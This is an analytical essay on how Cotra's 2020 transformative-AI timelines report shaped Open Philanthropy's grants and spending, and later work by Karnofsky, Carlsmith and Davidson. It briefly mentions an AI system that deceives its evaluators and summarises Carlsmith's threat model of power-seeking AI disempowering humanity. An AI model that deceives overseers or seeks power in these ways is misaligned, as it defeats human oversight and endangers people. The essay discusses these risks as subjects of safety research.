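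This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, who expected AI even sooner than Karnofsky did and so could hardly call Moravec's date ridiculous. It does not answer a sceptic, because it assumes that transformative AI will come around the middle of the century, which is what the sceptic doubts. Karnofsky accepted this and wrote that none of these points were arguments that the 2020 report was correct.

Alexander concluded in his 2022 review that Cotra had changed his view slightly. He was persuaded by Christiano's comparison of natural and human designs, because the gap between them is usually small enough for a model to allow for, and by Shulman's argument that new methods appear once the computation for them exists. But Cotra's forecast date was so close to the dates he already had from Metaculus and the surveys that he saw little to update.

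In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander also doubted that the choice between Cotra's date and Yudkowsky's earlier one affected any decision. In principle, a funder who expected to have 30 years should back slow research, and one who expected to have five should back fast research. But he observed that anyone with a promising AI safety project of either kind could expect a six- or seven-figure grant almost immediately, so funders did not have to choose.

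## What Open Philanthropy's documents and grants show

Alexander doubted that the choice of date affected any decision. Open Philanthropy published enough about its reasoning and grants for an outsider to check whether he was right. The record begins in 2016, four years before the report, and the foundation made its main decision about AI near the start of that period.

### What the foundation already believed in 2016

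In May 2016 the foundation announced that it would make risks from advanced AI a major priority for the year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and called the estimate moderately robust. Cotra later tested this estimate. Karnofsky was much more confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

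Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area even without the estimate, but that he needed it to rank the cause as highly as he planned to. He explained why he looked 20 years ahead in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that philanthropy often works by supporting the slow growth of organisations and research fields, and may take a very long time to produce results, so a funder should treat even a 20-year window as urgent. He also thought the stakes more than made up for a 90% chance that the work would not matter within that window. If so, raising the estimate from 10% to 15% would not change the ranking much.

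Giving AI priority mostly meant giving it staff time. Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make and considered senior staff scarcer than money. One of his principles was to support projects that would be useful in many scenarios "rather than trying to make precise predictions", and a funder who follows that principle has little use for an exact date.

Karnofsky admitted that the evidence behind the 10% was thin. The best survey of AI researchers he could find implied a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence within about 20 years, but he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. He put more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were friends of his and early in their careers. With three other researchers, they had listed the core unsolved problems in AI, and their combined guesses pointed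 to 10% or more. Because these conversations were undocumented, Karnofsky did not expect to convince outsiders.

He also looked at forecasts of when affordable computers would match a brain's processing power. He concluded from a colleague's review that this might already have happened, and that it was of very limited use for predicting what AI could do. Cotra later built her model on this line of evidence.

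So the 2020 report could add an argument that people outside those conversations could inspect, and a full probability distribution where the foundation had only a minimum for one date. It could also have changed the foundation's mind. Karnofsky was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a maximally thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 10%, and he thought his own estimate could not fall below that without at least another six to twelve months of work. Cotra's project took a little over a year. If she had estimated 2% by 2036, the lowest figure she considered defensible, the foundation would have had a reason, on its own stated terms, to make AI a lower priority. Her best guess was about 15%, and AI kept its place. Outsiders cannot easily see this influence, because the grant records would look the same if nobody had seriously checked the priority.

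### Where the foundation's documents cite the report

Open Philanthropy's annual plan for 2020 is the best evidence that the foundation wanted to know whether transformative AI might arrive soon. Its small research team had started on several questions about AI risk, but each took far longer than expected. According to *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, the team then dropped every question except whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. The foundation described this kind of research as a key input to its choice of causes.

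Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed Cotra's draft among the completed research, beside Carlsmith's report on the brain and a forecast by Tom Davidson, another researcher at the foundation. It did not connect any of them to a grant. The research team planned to work next on the risks that transformative AI might pose "and what that means for today's priorities", so it had not yet settled what the forecasts meant for priorities. The foundation expected to give more than $200 million across its main areas in 2021, the same figure it had used for 2020.

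The same plan describes a model that did influence a decision. Two staff members had built a simulation of how fast to spend money on causes such as global health, where results come within a lifetime and are easier to verify. It weighed investment returns against how quickly good opportunities disappear as the world improves and other donors step in. Karnofsky wrote that the simulation "informed our decision to allocate $100 million" to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but he did not link a model to a decision about AI in this way.

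In December 2020, three months after Cotra shared her draft, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy explained the foundation's grants for work on the laws, policies and institutions that affect AI in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He credits Cotra in a footnote for the wording of his definition of transformative AI. He refers readers to Karnofsky's 2016 companion post for the foundation's reasons for focusing on transformative AI.

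Muehlhauser worried that he often could not tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might favour development in countries with lower standards. He used a hypothetical $1 million grant to show how this doubt lowers expected value. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm reduces that to 20, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive does little to remove this doubt.

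His list has 37 grants from 2015 to 2020, including seven from 2018, two from 2019 and 17 from 2020. The increase in 2020 is weak evidence of the 2020 report's influence, because the list gives only the year of each grant and Cotra did not share her draft until September. Open Philanthropy also explained in a note that yearly spending in this area fluctuated with staff time and available opportunities. The number of grants is also a poor guide to the amount of money, because one of the two 2019 grants provided $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

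In October 2021 Open Philanthropy issued *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, the document in which it came closest to giving the 2020 report as a reason for spending. Applicants could request up to $1 million per project over two years for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their designers intend. The request opens with the background beliefs of two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who warned that these might not represent the views of the foundation as a whole. They thought it plausible that "later this century" advanced AI would do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people. A footnote to that sentence cites Cotra's report, two by Davidson and Karnofsky's series of essays on why this may be the most important century.

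The belief that such systems are plausible this century supports the call, but it is a much weaker claim than a median of 2050, and any one of the four sources would have been enough to justify it. Applicants had to explain how their results would help prevent specific failures, such as an AI system that deceives the people who evaluate it. The form had no question about when they expected such a system to exist, and two-year projects would have made sense on any timeline from ten years to fifty.

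Cotra went on to manage the foundation's grants for technical safety research until 2024. In November 2023 she invited proposals to build tests for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own) and to study the effects of language models on the world. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) explained the requests by citing the "surprisingly rapid progress" of systems like GPT-4 and experts' disagreement about what would come next. She did not mention her 2020 report.

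In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a list of key writings by its staff and put the 2020 report first under AI timelines. The foundation cautions in the introduction that the older pieces do not reflect recent developments and that it has no institutional view on AI. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, the chief executive defended the early decision to work on AI. He quoted Karnofsky's 2016 estimate at length and called it "very prescient in hindsight", but the review did not cite the 2020 report.

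In all these documents the report appears either as completed work or as a supporting citation, and nobody justifies a grant by its median or its early probabilities. The documents are limited evidence, because a foundation does not publish the conversations in which staff settle a budget, and Cotra took part in those conversations at Open Philanthropy. People who were there have given their own accounts, some of them years later. What the foundation wrote at the time is consistent with the report having made staff more confident in a priority they already had.

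### Grant totals

The grants might show an influence that the documents do not. If the 2020 report had raised the foundation's estimate of the value of AI safety work, its spending on AI should have risen soon afterwards, and by more than its other giving.

This is hard to test with the foundation's public grants database, which records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it is awarded, so one decision can dominate a year's total. Two of the largest AI grants came well before the 2020 report: $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in 2017 and $55 million for CSET in 2019. In 2021 the foundation gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley a five-year grant of $11 million. The database also leaves out most of the money the foundation directs for donors other than its main funder, Good Ventures, which belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Those other donors supplied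 about 15% of the total in 2024, and Open Philanthropy described the database as an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work.

*Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants from the database, fits a straight line to the yearly totals. The line rises by about $9 million a year in 2020 dollars but accounts for only 40% of the variation between years. The analysis projects a total of $105 million for 2025.

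The foundation has published its own totals for the most recent years. The table lists these alongside a few large awards, so its figures do not form a single series.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | One grant to OpenAI over three years |
| 2019 | $55 million | One grant to found CSET, over five years |
| 2022 | $16.6 million | Projects chosen from the 2021 call for proposals |
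| 2024 | about $50 million | Technical safety research only |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and building the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same three areas |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | The same three areas |

The 2022 figure comes from Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The last three rows come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in 2026 by Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has been called since 2025.

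Any effect the 2020 report had on spending by 2022 was small compared with the grants the foundation had already made. The money from the 2021 call, which has the clearest documentary link to the report, came to less than a third of the CSET grant. Technical safety grants peaked in 2022, which is consistent with the report affecting budgets after a year or two, but also with growth in the foundation's overall giving. Total giving rose from over $200 million in 2020 to more than $750 million in 2023, and Open Philanthropy said it nearly doubled over the last two of those years. AI grants would have risen substantially even if their share of the total had stayed the same. The totals vary too much from year to year to separate the two explanations.

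Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants fell between 2022 and 2024, despite the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Part of the reason may be the collapse earlier that month of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund was the other large donor in the field. Open Philanthropy responded by pausing most new commitments to reducing catastrophic risks while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. In a review of 2024, its chief executive gave other reasons. He called that year's technical safety spending of $50 million "too slow", and blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that better AI systems were making safety research more productive, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models.

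The large rise in AI commitments came in 2025 and 2026. They grew by $183 million between 2024 and 2025, about 20 times the yearly increase in the older trend. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Growth in total giving explains some of this, but the total was only a little over $1 billion in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, so AI funding was growing much faster than the rest. The foundation's biosecurity grants grew almost as fast, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, so the cause is probably broader than a change in its view of AI alignment.

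Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for increasing its spending concern what AI systems can do now. The first motivation in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research is to find safety techniques for agents that are nearly at human level. By then the foundation was acting on a much earlier date for transformative AI than the 2020 report's median of 2050, so that median cannot have driven the increase. If anything, a planner who still expected transformative AI in 2050 would have spent less.

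### How a timeline affects the pace of spending

A foundation with a fixed fortune gains something by waiting, because its money earns a return and its staff learn which projects work. In 2016 Karnofsky described a strong form of this argument that he had once found persuasive. According to this argument, AI methods would have changed so much by the time transformative AI arrived that earlier technical safety research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because of the 10% estimate. If transformative AI might come within 20 years, its methods might resemble those already in use, and early work would matter most in those scenarios.

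Waiting also risks transformative AI arriving before the money can affect it. That risk depends on the shape of the probability distribution over arrival dates as well as its median.

In January 2021, four months after sharing her forecast, Cotra was still working on part of the calculation that would turn it into a budget. She described this work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, in terms of the "last dollar". A foundation that means to give away its whole fortune should make a grant only if it does more good than the least useful grant the foundation would otherwise make with the same money, perhaps decades later. If transformative AI comes early, much of the fortune may never do any good, so more projects pass this test and the foundation should fund more of them now. A week after the interview, Cotra wrote in *AMA*, a public question session, that she was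 trying to estimate how much existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, the "last long-termist dollar" could remove.

A small example shows how much the date can matter. Suppose a funder sets aside $1 billion for AI safety in 2020 and earns 5% a year after inflation. Suppose also that transformative AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year, and that money spent after it arrives does no good. A median arrival date of 2050 then means a 2.3% chance each year, and a median of 2030 means 6.7%.

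A dollar held for one year becomes $1.05, but it is useful only if transformative AI has not arrived by then. With a 2050 median, the chance of that is 0.977, so the held dollar is worth 1.05 × 0.977, or about $1.03, which is more than a dollar spent now. With a 2030 median, the chance is 0.933 and the held dollar is worth only about $0.98. Holding and spending are equally good when the median is about 14 years away.

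A funder who followed this rule literally would spend either nothing or everything. But real funders run out of good projects if they spend too fast. One way to account for this is to assume that each doubling of a year's budget adds the same amount of useful work. The best plan is then to spend a fixed share of the remaining money every year, equal to the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives.

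| | Median 2050 | Median 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival each year | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Best budget for 2020 | $23 million | $67 million |
| Best budget for 2030, if AI has not arrived | $30 million | $55 million |
| Total spent from 2020 to 2029 | $257 million | $612 million |

Moving the median from 2050 to 2030 almost triples the first budget. It also changes which projects are worth funding. A programme that needs ten years to produce results, such as training a new generation of researchers, keeps 79% of its value with a 2050 median but only 50% with a 2030 median.

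The example assumes a constant annual chance of transformative AI, but the 2020 report does not. A constant chance with a 2050 median implies a 31% chance by 2036, about twice Cotra's 15%. Her figure works out to roughly 1% a year, and Karnofsky's 2016 minimum of 10% over 20 years works out to about 0.5% a year. At either rate, a dollar held for a year gains about 4% in expected value. By this arithmetic, the 2020 report gave the foundation no new reason to hurry, and anyone who planned around the report's curve had a mild reason to be patient in the early years.

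Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a fuller version of this calculation in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In their model, funders turn money into research and influence, and the chance of a good outcome depends on how much of both exists when AGI arrives. Readers can enter their own timelines. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders worried about AI should together spend at least 5% of their capital on this work each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They put the actual rate at 3% at most. In the simple example above, 3% would be about right for a median in the 2040s, and 5% for a median about 14 years away.

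By early 2025, Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster". Its chief executive called this a central and open question because timelines had "seemingly shortened". He wrote that a major consideration was whether the foundation could find enough good projects to spend the money on quickly. The foundation also had a deadline unrelated to AI, since Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes.

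### Two contests for arguments that would change the estimates

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's charitable fund, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would shift its probabilities about AGI. Beckstead, who had co-written the background section of the 2021 call for proposals, ran the fund. The fund put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if it arrived by 2070, at 15%. The largest prizes were for arguments that would move these numbers a long way in either direction. The 2020 report's curve gives roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so the fund's timeline was already longer, although AGI and transformative AI are not quite the same thing.

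The prize was based on the idea that a better estimate could be worth more to a funder than most grants. That idea was never tested, because FTX went bankrupt in November, six weeks before the closing date, and the fund's staff resigned without awarding the prizes.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes and almost the same questions, about the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. One of the two first prizes went to an essay about timing, *AGI and the EMH* by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that market prices already reflect what investors know.) The essay argued that people who expect to become very rich or die soon have less reason to save, and that lower saving pushes up interest rates. Long-term interest rates were low after inflation, so investors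 apparently did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. The other five winning entries dealt mainly with the size of the risk.

The prize-winning argument about timing supported a date at least as late as the one in the 2020 report. If it had persuaded Open Philanthropy, the natural response would have been to spend more slowly. Instead, Cotra's calls for proposals, prompted by GPT-4, went out that November, and commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy did not mention the contest when it explained why it wanted to move faster.

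## How public arguments for transformative AI this century used the report

Open Philanthropy's own documents mostly cited the 2020 report in passing, but Karnofsky used it heavily in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series for the general public on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that this century could be the most important in human history because people may build AI that takes over scientific research. Most of the series summarises longer technical reports, many of them from Open Philanthropy.

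### The argument, premise by premise

Karnofsky's first premise is that transformative AI has about a two in three chance of arriving by 2100. He was thinking specifically of PASTA, his name for a process that automates scientific and technological advancement.

The second premise is that such AI would change the world more than almost anyone expects. If it arrived, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. Their successors might be digital people (computer simulations of human minds) or AI systems with goals nobody intended. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whoever was in charge could set up a galaxy-wide civilisation that would stay stable for billions of years.

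Multiplying these gives about a one-in-three chance that human control ends this century and a one-in-six chance that the outcome is also permanent. Elsewhere in the series, he put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30%.

The 2020 report bears only on the first premise. Karnofsky relied on economics for the second. Through most of history, more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output fed more people, so growth tended to speed up. Growth has been fairly steady in the last two centuries, and richer families have had fewer children. AI researchers could be copied, so extra output could again buy extra researchers. He thought the world economy might then grow by 100% a year or more, instead of a few percent.

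He considered this the weakest point in the series. AI that automated 99% of research might speed it up very little if the last 1%, such as running experiments or getting regulatory approval, still moved at a human pace. He answered that AI would need to fully automate only a few activities, such as making better computers, solar panels and mining robots, to set off explosive growth, but he admitted he had not shown this thoroughly. He also called his discussion of permanence "pretty hand-wavy" and told readers that the philosopher William MacAskill would cover it in his forthcoming book *What We Owe the Future*. If the changes were not permanent, the argument would still support the claim that this is humanity's last chance to shape what comes next.

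The third premise is that people should therefore do something now, and Karnofsky was much less definite about this. He ended with a "call to vigilance" and told readers not to rush into action. People who fear a careless race to build AI want to slow it down, while people who fear that the wrong country will win want their own side to go faster, so the same step can look vital to one group and harmful to the other. He recommended only work that seemed useful either way, such as technical safety research. His list of open questions included whether transformative AI was 10 to 20 years off or much further, which a distribution as wide as Cotra's could not settle.

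### What the 2020 report contributes

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compared AI to heating water to explain why he wanted a model like Cotra's. Water at 150° Fahrenheit is not bubbling, but someone who knows that it started at 70° and boils at 212° can predict that it will boil. He did not expect AI to look steadily more impressive on the way to transforming the world. It might match insects, then mice, then monkeys, and show few signs of being able to do science until very late. He therefore needed a measurable quantity that rose towards a threshold, and Cotra's model used training compute.

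Karnofsky also used the model to explain why AI had been unimpressive for decades. In Cotra's comparison, a parameter in an AI model corresponds roughly to a synapse in a brain. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was somewhat smaller than a mouse brain and would have to grow 100 to 1,000 times to come within range of a human one. Large models before 2020 were closer to a honeybee brain. A reader could therefore accept AI's past record and still expect a great deal from the next few decades. Karnofsky cited a comparison by an Open Philanthropy intern, who found that AI could apparently match the most impressive honeybee abilities he could identify, using about a thousandth of the computation. This is weak support, because bees do many more things than the AI systems in the comparison.

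He warned that the framework was new and complicated, and that nobody should treat its forecasts as highly reliable. He still found it the most informative forecast and said it was the main factor in his own probabilities. He wrote that its advantage over intuition was that people could state and dispute each assumption separately.

### The supports that stood beside it

In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 AI researchers, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers implied about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, close to Karnofsky's figures. But when Grace's team asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automated, the median answer was about 2138 instead of about 2061. Respondents also expected machines to automate AI research around 2104, decades after they expected machines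 to do every task. Cotra had pointed out both inconsistencies in the 2020 report. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard, and described the survey as consistent with his view but possibly not very informative.

In his work on semi-informative priors, Davidson asked what someone should predict about AI if they knew little more than how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. He started from the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far.

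Under the textbook answer to the puzzle, an event that has not happened in N trials has a probability of 1/(N + 2) of happening on the next one. If each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, counts as a trial, there had been 65 failures by 2021. The chance of success within m years is then m/(66 + m), or 19% by 2036, 37% by 2060 and 54% by 2100.

These figures are too high because the textbook rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year. If a forecaster instead gives 1956 a 1 in 300 chance, 66 becomes 364 and the probabilities drop to 4%, 10% and 18%. Counting researchers or computation instead of years raises the near-term figures, because both have grown so fast that the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

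Davidson's best guesses for the probability of artificial general intelligence were 8% by 2036 (range 1 to 18%), 13% by 2060 (3 to 25%) and 20% by 2100 (5 to 35%). He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do and what they cost. Cold Takes treats his figures as a starting point to adjust with detailed evidence, and the 2020 report is the main such evidence in the series.

Karnofsky expected readers to object that the world economy does not change that fast. He replied that steady growth is only about two centuries old. David Roodman had fitted a model to thousands of years of economic data and found that, if the earlier acceleration resumed, growth would become explosive between 2043 and 2065. Roodman advised treating this result loosely because his model could not fully account for the industrial revolution.

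Other researchers doubted that the historical data showed smooth acceleration. In case they were right, Karnofsky cited a 2000 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson treated history as a series of separate growth modes, each much faster than the last. Hanson's extrapolation also predicted a dramatic speed-up within about a century. Both results make a transformation this century look less strange, but neither involves AI, and Karnofsky said the steadiness of recent growth still made him especially sceptical of one before 2036.

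Another objection is that the claim that this is the most important century carries a heavy burden of proof, because very few centuries can be. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are at least 1,000 candidates, and if civilisation lasts billions of years there are tens of millions. Karnofsky answered that people living near the start of such a long history are not typical. If there is a 10% chance that humans launch a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, each of the next 100 centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. That was still about 100 times lower than his own estimate, and he accepted that he needed other evidence to justify the difference.

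He narrowed it with more signs that the present is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and if it kept growing at today's rate for another 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to hold several economies the size of today's world economy. This is a good answer to someone who thinks transformative AI is too wild to consider, but it helps very little in choosing between 2050 and 2150 as the arrival date.

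### The argument without the report

Karnofsky gave conditional probabilities for everything after the first premise, so a reader can replace his forecast and see how the conclusion changes. The last two columns are minimums because he said "at least" 50% at each step.

| Source of the forecast | Transformative AI by 2100 | Humans no longer the main force | And a stable galaxy-wide civilisation |
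|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 report, best guess | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 2017 survey of researchers | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 2020 report, evolution anchor alone | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Davidson's priors | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The claim that transformative AI is more likely than not this century depends heavily on the 2020 report. Karnofsky's 67% estimate implies odds eight times higher than Davidson's 20%, and the report supplies most of that increase. A reader who trusted the survey could drop the report and reach nearly the same estimate, but Karnofsky gave good reasons not to trust the survey much. Without either source, only Davidson's priors are left.

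The weaker claim, that there is a serious chance of transformative AI this century, still holds. Even a 10% chance that humans stop being the main force in the world would be alarming, and it is 100 times Karnofsky's starting figure of 1 in 1,000.

The evidence Karnofsky used is less independent than it looks. Davidson's priors, Roodman's projection and the 2020 report all came from Open Philanthropy, whose staff had talked to one another about AI for years. The survey and Hanson's paper are the main quantitative evidence from outside Open Philanthropy, and he put little weight on either.

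### From a distribution to a single figure

Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's speed Cotra had used, drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 and published it in 2022. The paper divides the danger into premises, each depending on the ones before. The first three are that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build a certain kind of AI system, that people have strong incentives to build it, and that safe versions are harder to build than unsafe ones. The rest are that some of the unsafe systems seek power, that they do so on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity, and that this is a catastrophe.

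These systems, which he called APS systems, outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or hacking. They also make plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans.

Carlsmith put about 65% on the first premise. He said his view came partly from Open Philanthropy's research, and listed three "quick data points". The first was Cotra's probability of more than 65% by 2070. The second was Metaculus's median date for the first AGI, which was then 2038. The third was the 2017 survey, whose figures he advised readers not to weigh heavily.

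His figure is nearly the same as Cotra's, but he did not simply copy hers. An APS system can fall well short of transformative AI, so if Cotra's 65% was right, the probability of an APS system should have been higher. He said he could imagine going somewhat lower, and found anything under 10% "weirdly confident".

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is a product of conditional probabilities, so it rises and falls in proportion to each one. Certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 would have raised his estimate by only about half, while Davidson's priors, which imply a probability of roughly 15%, would have cut it to less than a quarter of its value. The 2020 report and the other forecasts therefore defended his argument against the objection that such systems are too far away to worry about, but could add little beyond that. His disagreements with sceptics were about later steps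 in the argument.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) set out the premises of Carlsmith's 2021 draft beside a simplified version. The simplified version replaced his 2070 date for the arrival of the relevant systems with the "not-too-distant future".

| Text | Figure | Qualifications kept | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's explainer | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 | Probably too early in the near term and too late beyond 50 years; not highly reliable | Weights on the six anchors |
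| Cold Takes, outline of the series | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 | No expert consensus supports or contradicts the claims | The gap between Cotra's figures and Karnofsky's |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Over 65% by 2070 | Such forecasts are difficult and loosely defined | The spread of the distribution; obstacles other than compute |
| *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | None | None | The date and the probability |

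Karnofsky largely respected Cotra's request not to spread her results without the reasoning, and his explainer is as long as a long magazine article. By the 2023 review, the forecast had become a background assumption that a reader could accept without having heard of the report.

The public case for worrying about AI also predated the report. Karnofsky referred readers to a 2018 Vox article by Kelsey Piper for a short introduction to the danger of misaligned AI, and to books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for a longer one.

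### Urgency from a median near 2050

Karnofsky could use a forecast with a median date 30 years away to argue for starting work now because his conclusion depends on the probability by 2100 and very little on the median. Cotra's conservative version, with a median of 2090, puts slightly more than half the probability before 2100. That gives at least a 25% chance that humans lose their central role this century, compared with 40% under her best guess.

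The case for starting early depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives early and on how long preparation takes. Under Cotra's forecast, someone who waited until 2036 for experts to agree would have a more than 10% chance of being too late, and someone who waited until 2050 would have a nearly 50% chance. To explain why he would not wait for a mature field, Karnofsky compared the situation to the first weeks of COVID-19, when case numbers were small but growing exponentially, and to a version of climate change that had only just begun, before any field of climate science existed.

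This reasoning would apply to any cause with high enough stakes, and Karnofsky acknowledged that most people who claim galaxy-wide importance for their cause must be wrong. He thought the test was whether better arguments supported the claim. A detailed model with published reviews gave his case support that a bare forecast of "10% by 2036" could not have.

### Did the date reassure people?

Readers can also take a quoted median of 2050 or 2055 to mean that there is probably plenty of time. Yudkowsky later made a version of this objection when he complained that the foundation had promoted long timelines. Karnofsky's explainer gives the objection some support. He wrote that the 2020 report's forecast seemed to him more likely to be too late than too early, and that its treatment of long tasks definitely erred in that direction. But he preferred "to err on the conservative side", so he kept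 his own estimates close to Cotra's.

The word "conservative" surprised one reader, who thought a cautious planner would assume an early date because it leaves less time to prepare. Karnofsky replied that the burden of argument should fall on whoever wants to raise the priority of a new issue. Another reader objected that the arrival of transformative AI was the wrong deadline, since events might slip out of human control before then. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought AI would still have to become far more capable than it was in 2021 for that to happen.

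The defence of the later date is that few readers in 2021 expected anything sooner. Karnofsky assumed that most people would find the subject too wild to take seriously, and even AI researchers gave a median of 2138 for the automation of every occupation. He was writing mainly for readers with expectations like these, to whom 2055 was startlingly early, but people already working on AI safety read him too, and for those who expected transformative AI by 2035, the same date was a reason to relax.

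Citations cannot show which of these effects was larger, or whether the forecast changed many minds. Karnofsky wrote that he had resisted these ideas for years mainly because it seemed absurd that anyone should happen to live at such an important time. It helped him to see that every alternative also places people alive today near the very beginning of a long history. He added that he believed the hypothesis more strongly after the technical reports, including Cotra's, and their reviews, but he did not describe the forecast as the main reason he changed his mind.

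Surveys from that time measured how dangerous people thought AI was, but not what had persuaded them. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. In a private survey for Carlsmith's report, estimates of the chance of catastrophe before 2070 ranged from under 1% to over 50%. Karnofsky thought this was a fair picture of the field. Even the people who had thought longest about AI risk disagreed about how hard the alignment problem would be, and a better forecast of when transformative AI would arrive would not have settled that disagreement.

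## Later models of takeoff and growth that reused its compute estimates

Karnofsky and Carlsmith used the 2020 report to support one premise of an argument. Economic modellers needed a specific figure for how much computation it takes to automate work, so that they could simulate how AI spreads through an economy, and Cotra had published an estimate.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy reused Cotra's compute estimate in a long 2023 draft, *Takeoff speeds report*. While Cotra had asked when transformative AI would arrive, Davidson asked how long takeoff would last. He measured this as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

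Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. A plumber diagnosing a faulty boiler is doing a cognitive task. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In his model, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations could profitably rearrange their work to use AI for it within a year, and it can automate the task only if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it.

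He argued that the length of takeoff matters for strategy because a short one leaves people less time to notice warning signs and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A short takeoff also makes it more likely that one developer gets far ahead of the rest.

### What Davidson took from Cotra

Davidson gave the median compute requirement in Cotra's best-guess forecast as 1e35 FLOP. He raised it tenfold to 1e36, explaining in one line of a footnote that he was forecasting AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, which he thought harder to build than transformative AI. His simulations, like Cotra's forecast, used a probability distribution over the requirement.

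Like Cotra, he measured progress in effective compute, which combines spending, chip prices and algorithms. His model also used her estimate of the computation needed to run such a system, her chip price data and her discount on algorithmic progress.

Changing Cotra's numbers changes Davidson's dates, which is much better evidence of influence than a citation. However, the two worked at the same foundation, and Cotra commented on his draft.

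### The effective FLOP gap

To forecast takeoff as well as arrival, Davidson needed a second threshold, the effective compute required to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. He called the distance between the two thresholds the effective FLOP gap and considered it the most important uncertain input after the compute requirement itself.

Nobody can measure the gap directly, so he collected indirect evidence and gave each kind a weight from 1 to 5.

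| Evidence | What Davidson compared | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | Training on tasks of seconds and on tasks of months | More than 5 | 2 |
| Different kinds of task | Compute that AI needs for easy and hard kinds of work | About 5 | 4 |
| One kind of task | Gains in language and in Go from larger training runs | About 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Humans with chimpanzees and rats | About 3 | 2 |
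| Human brains | Brain volume and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |

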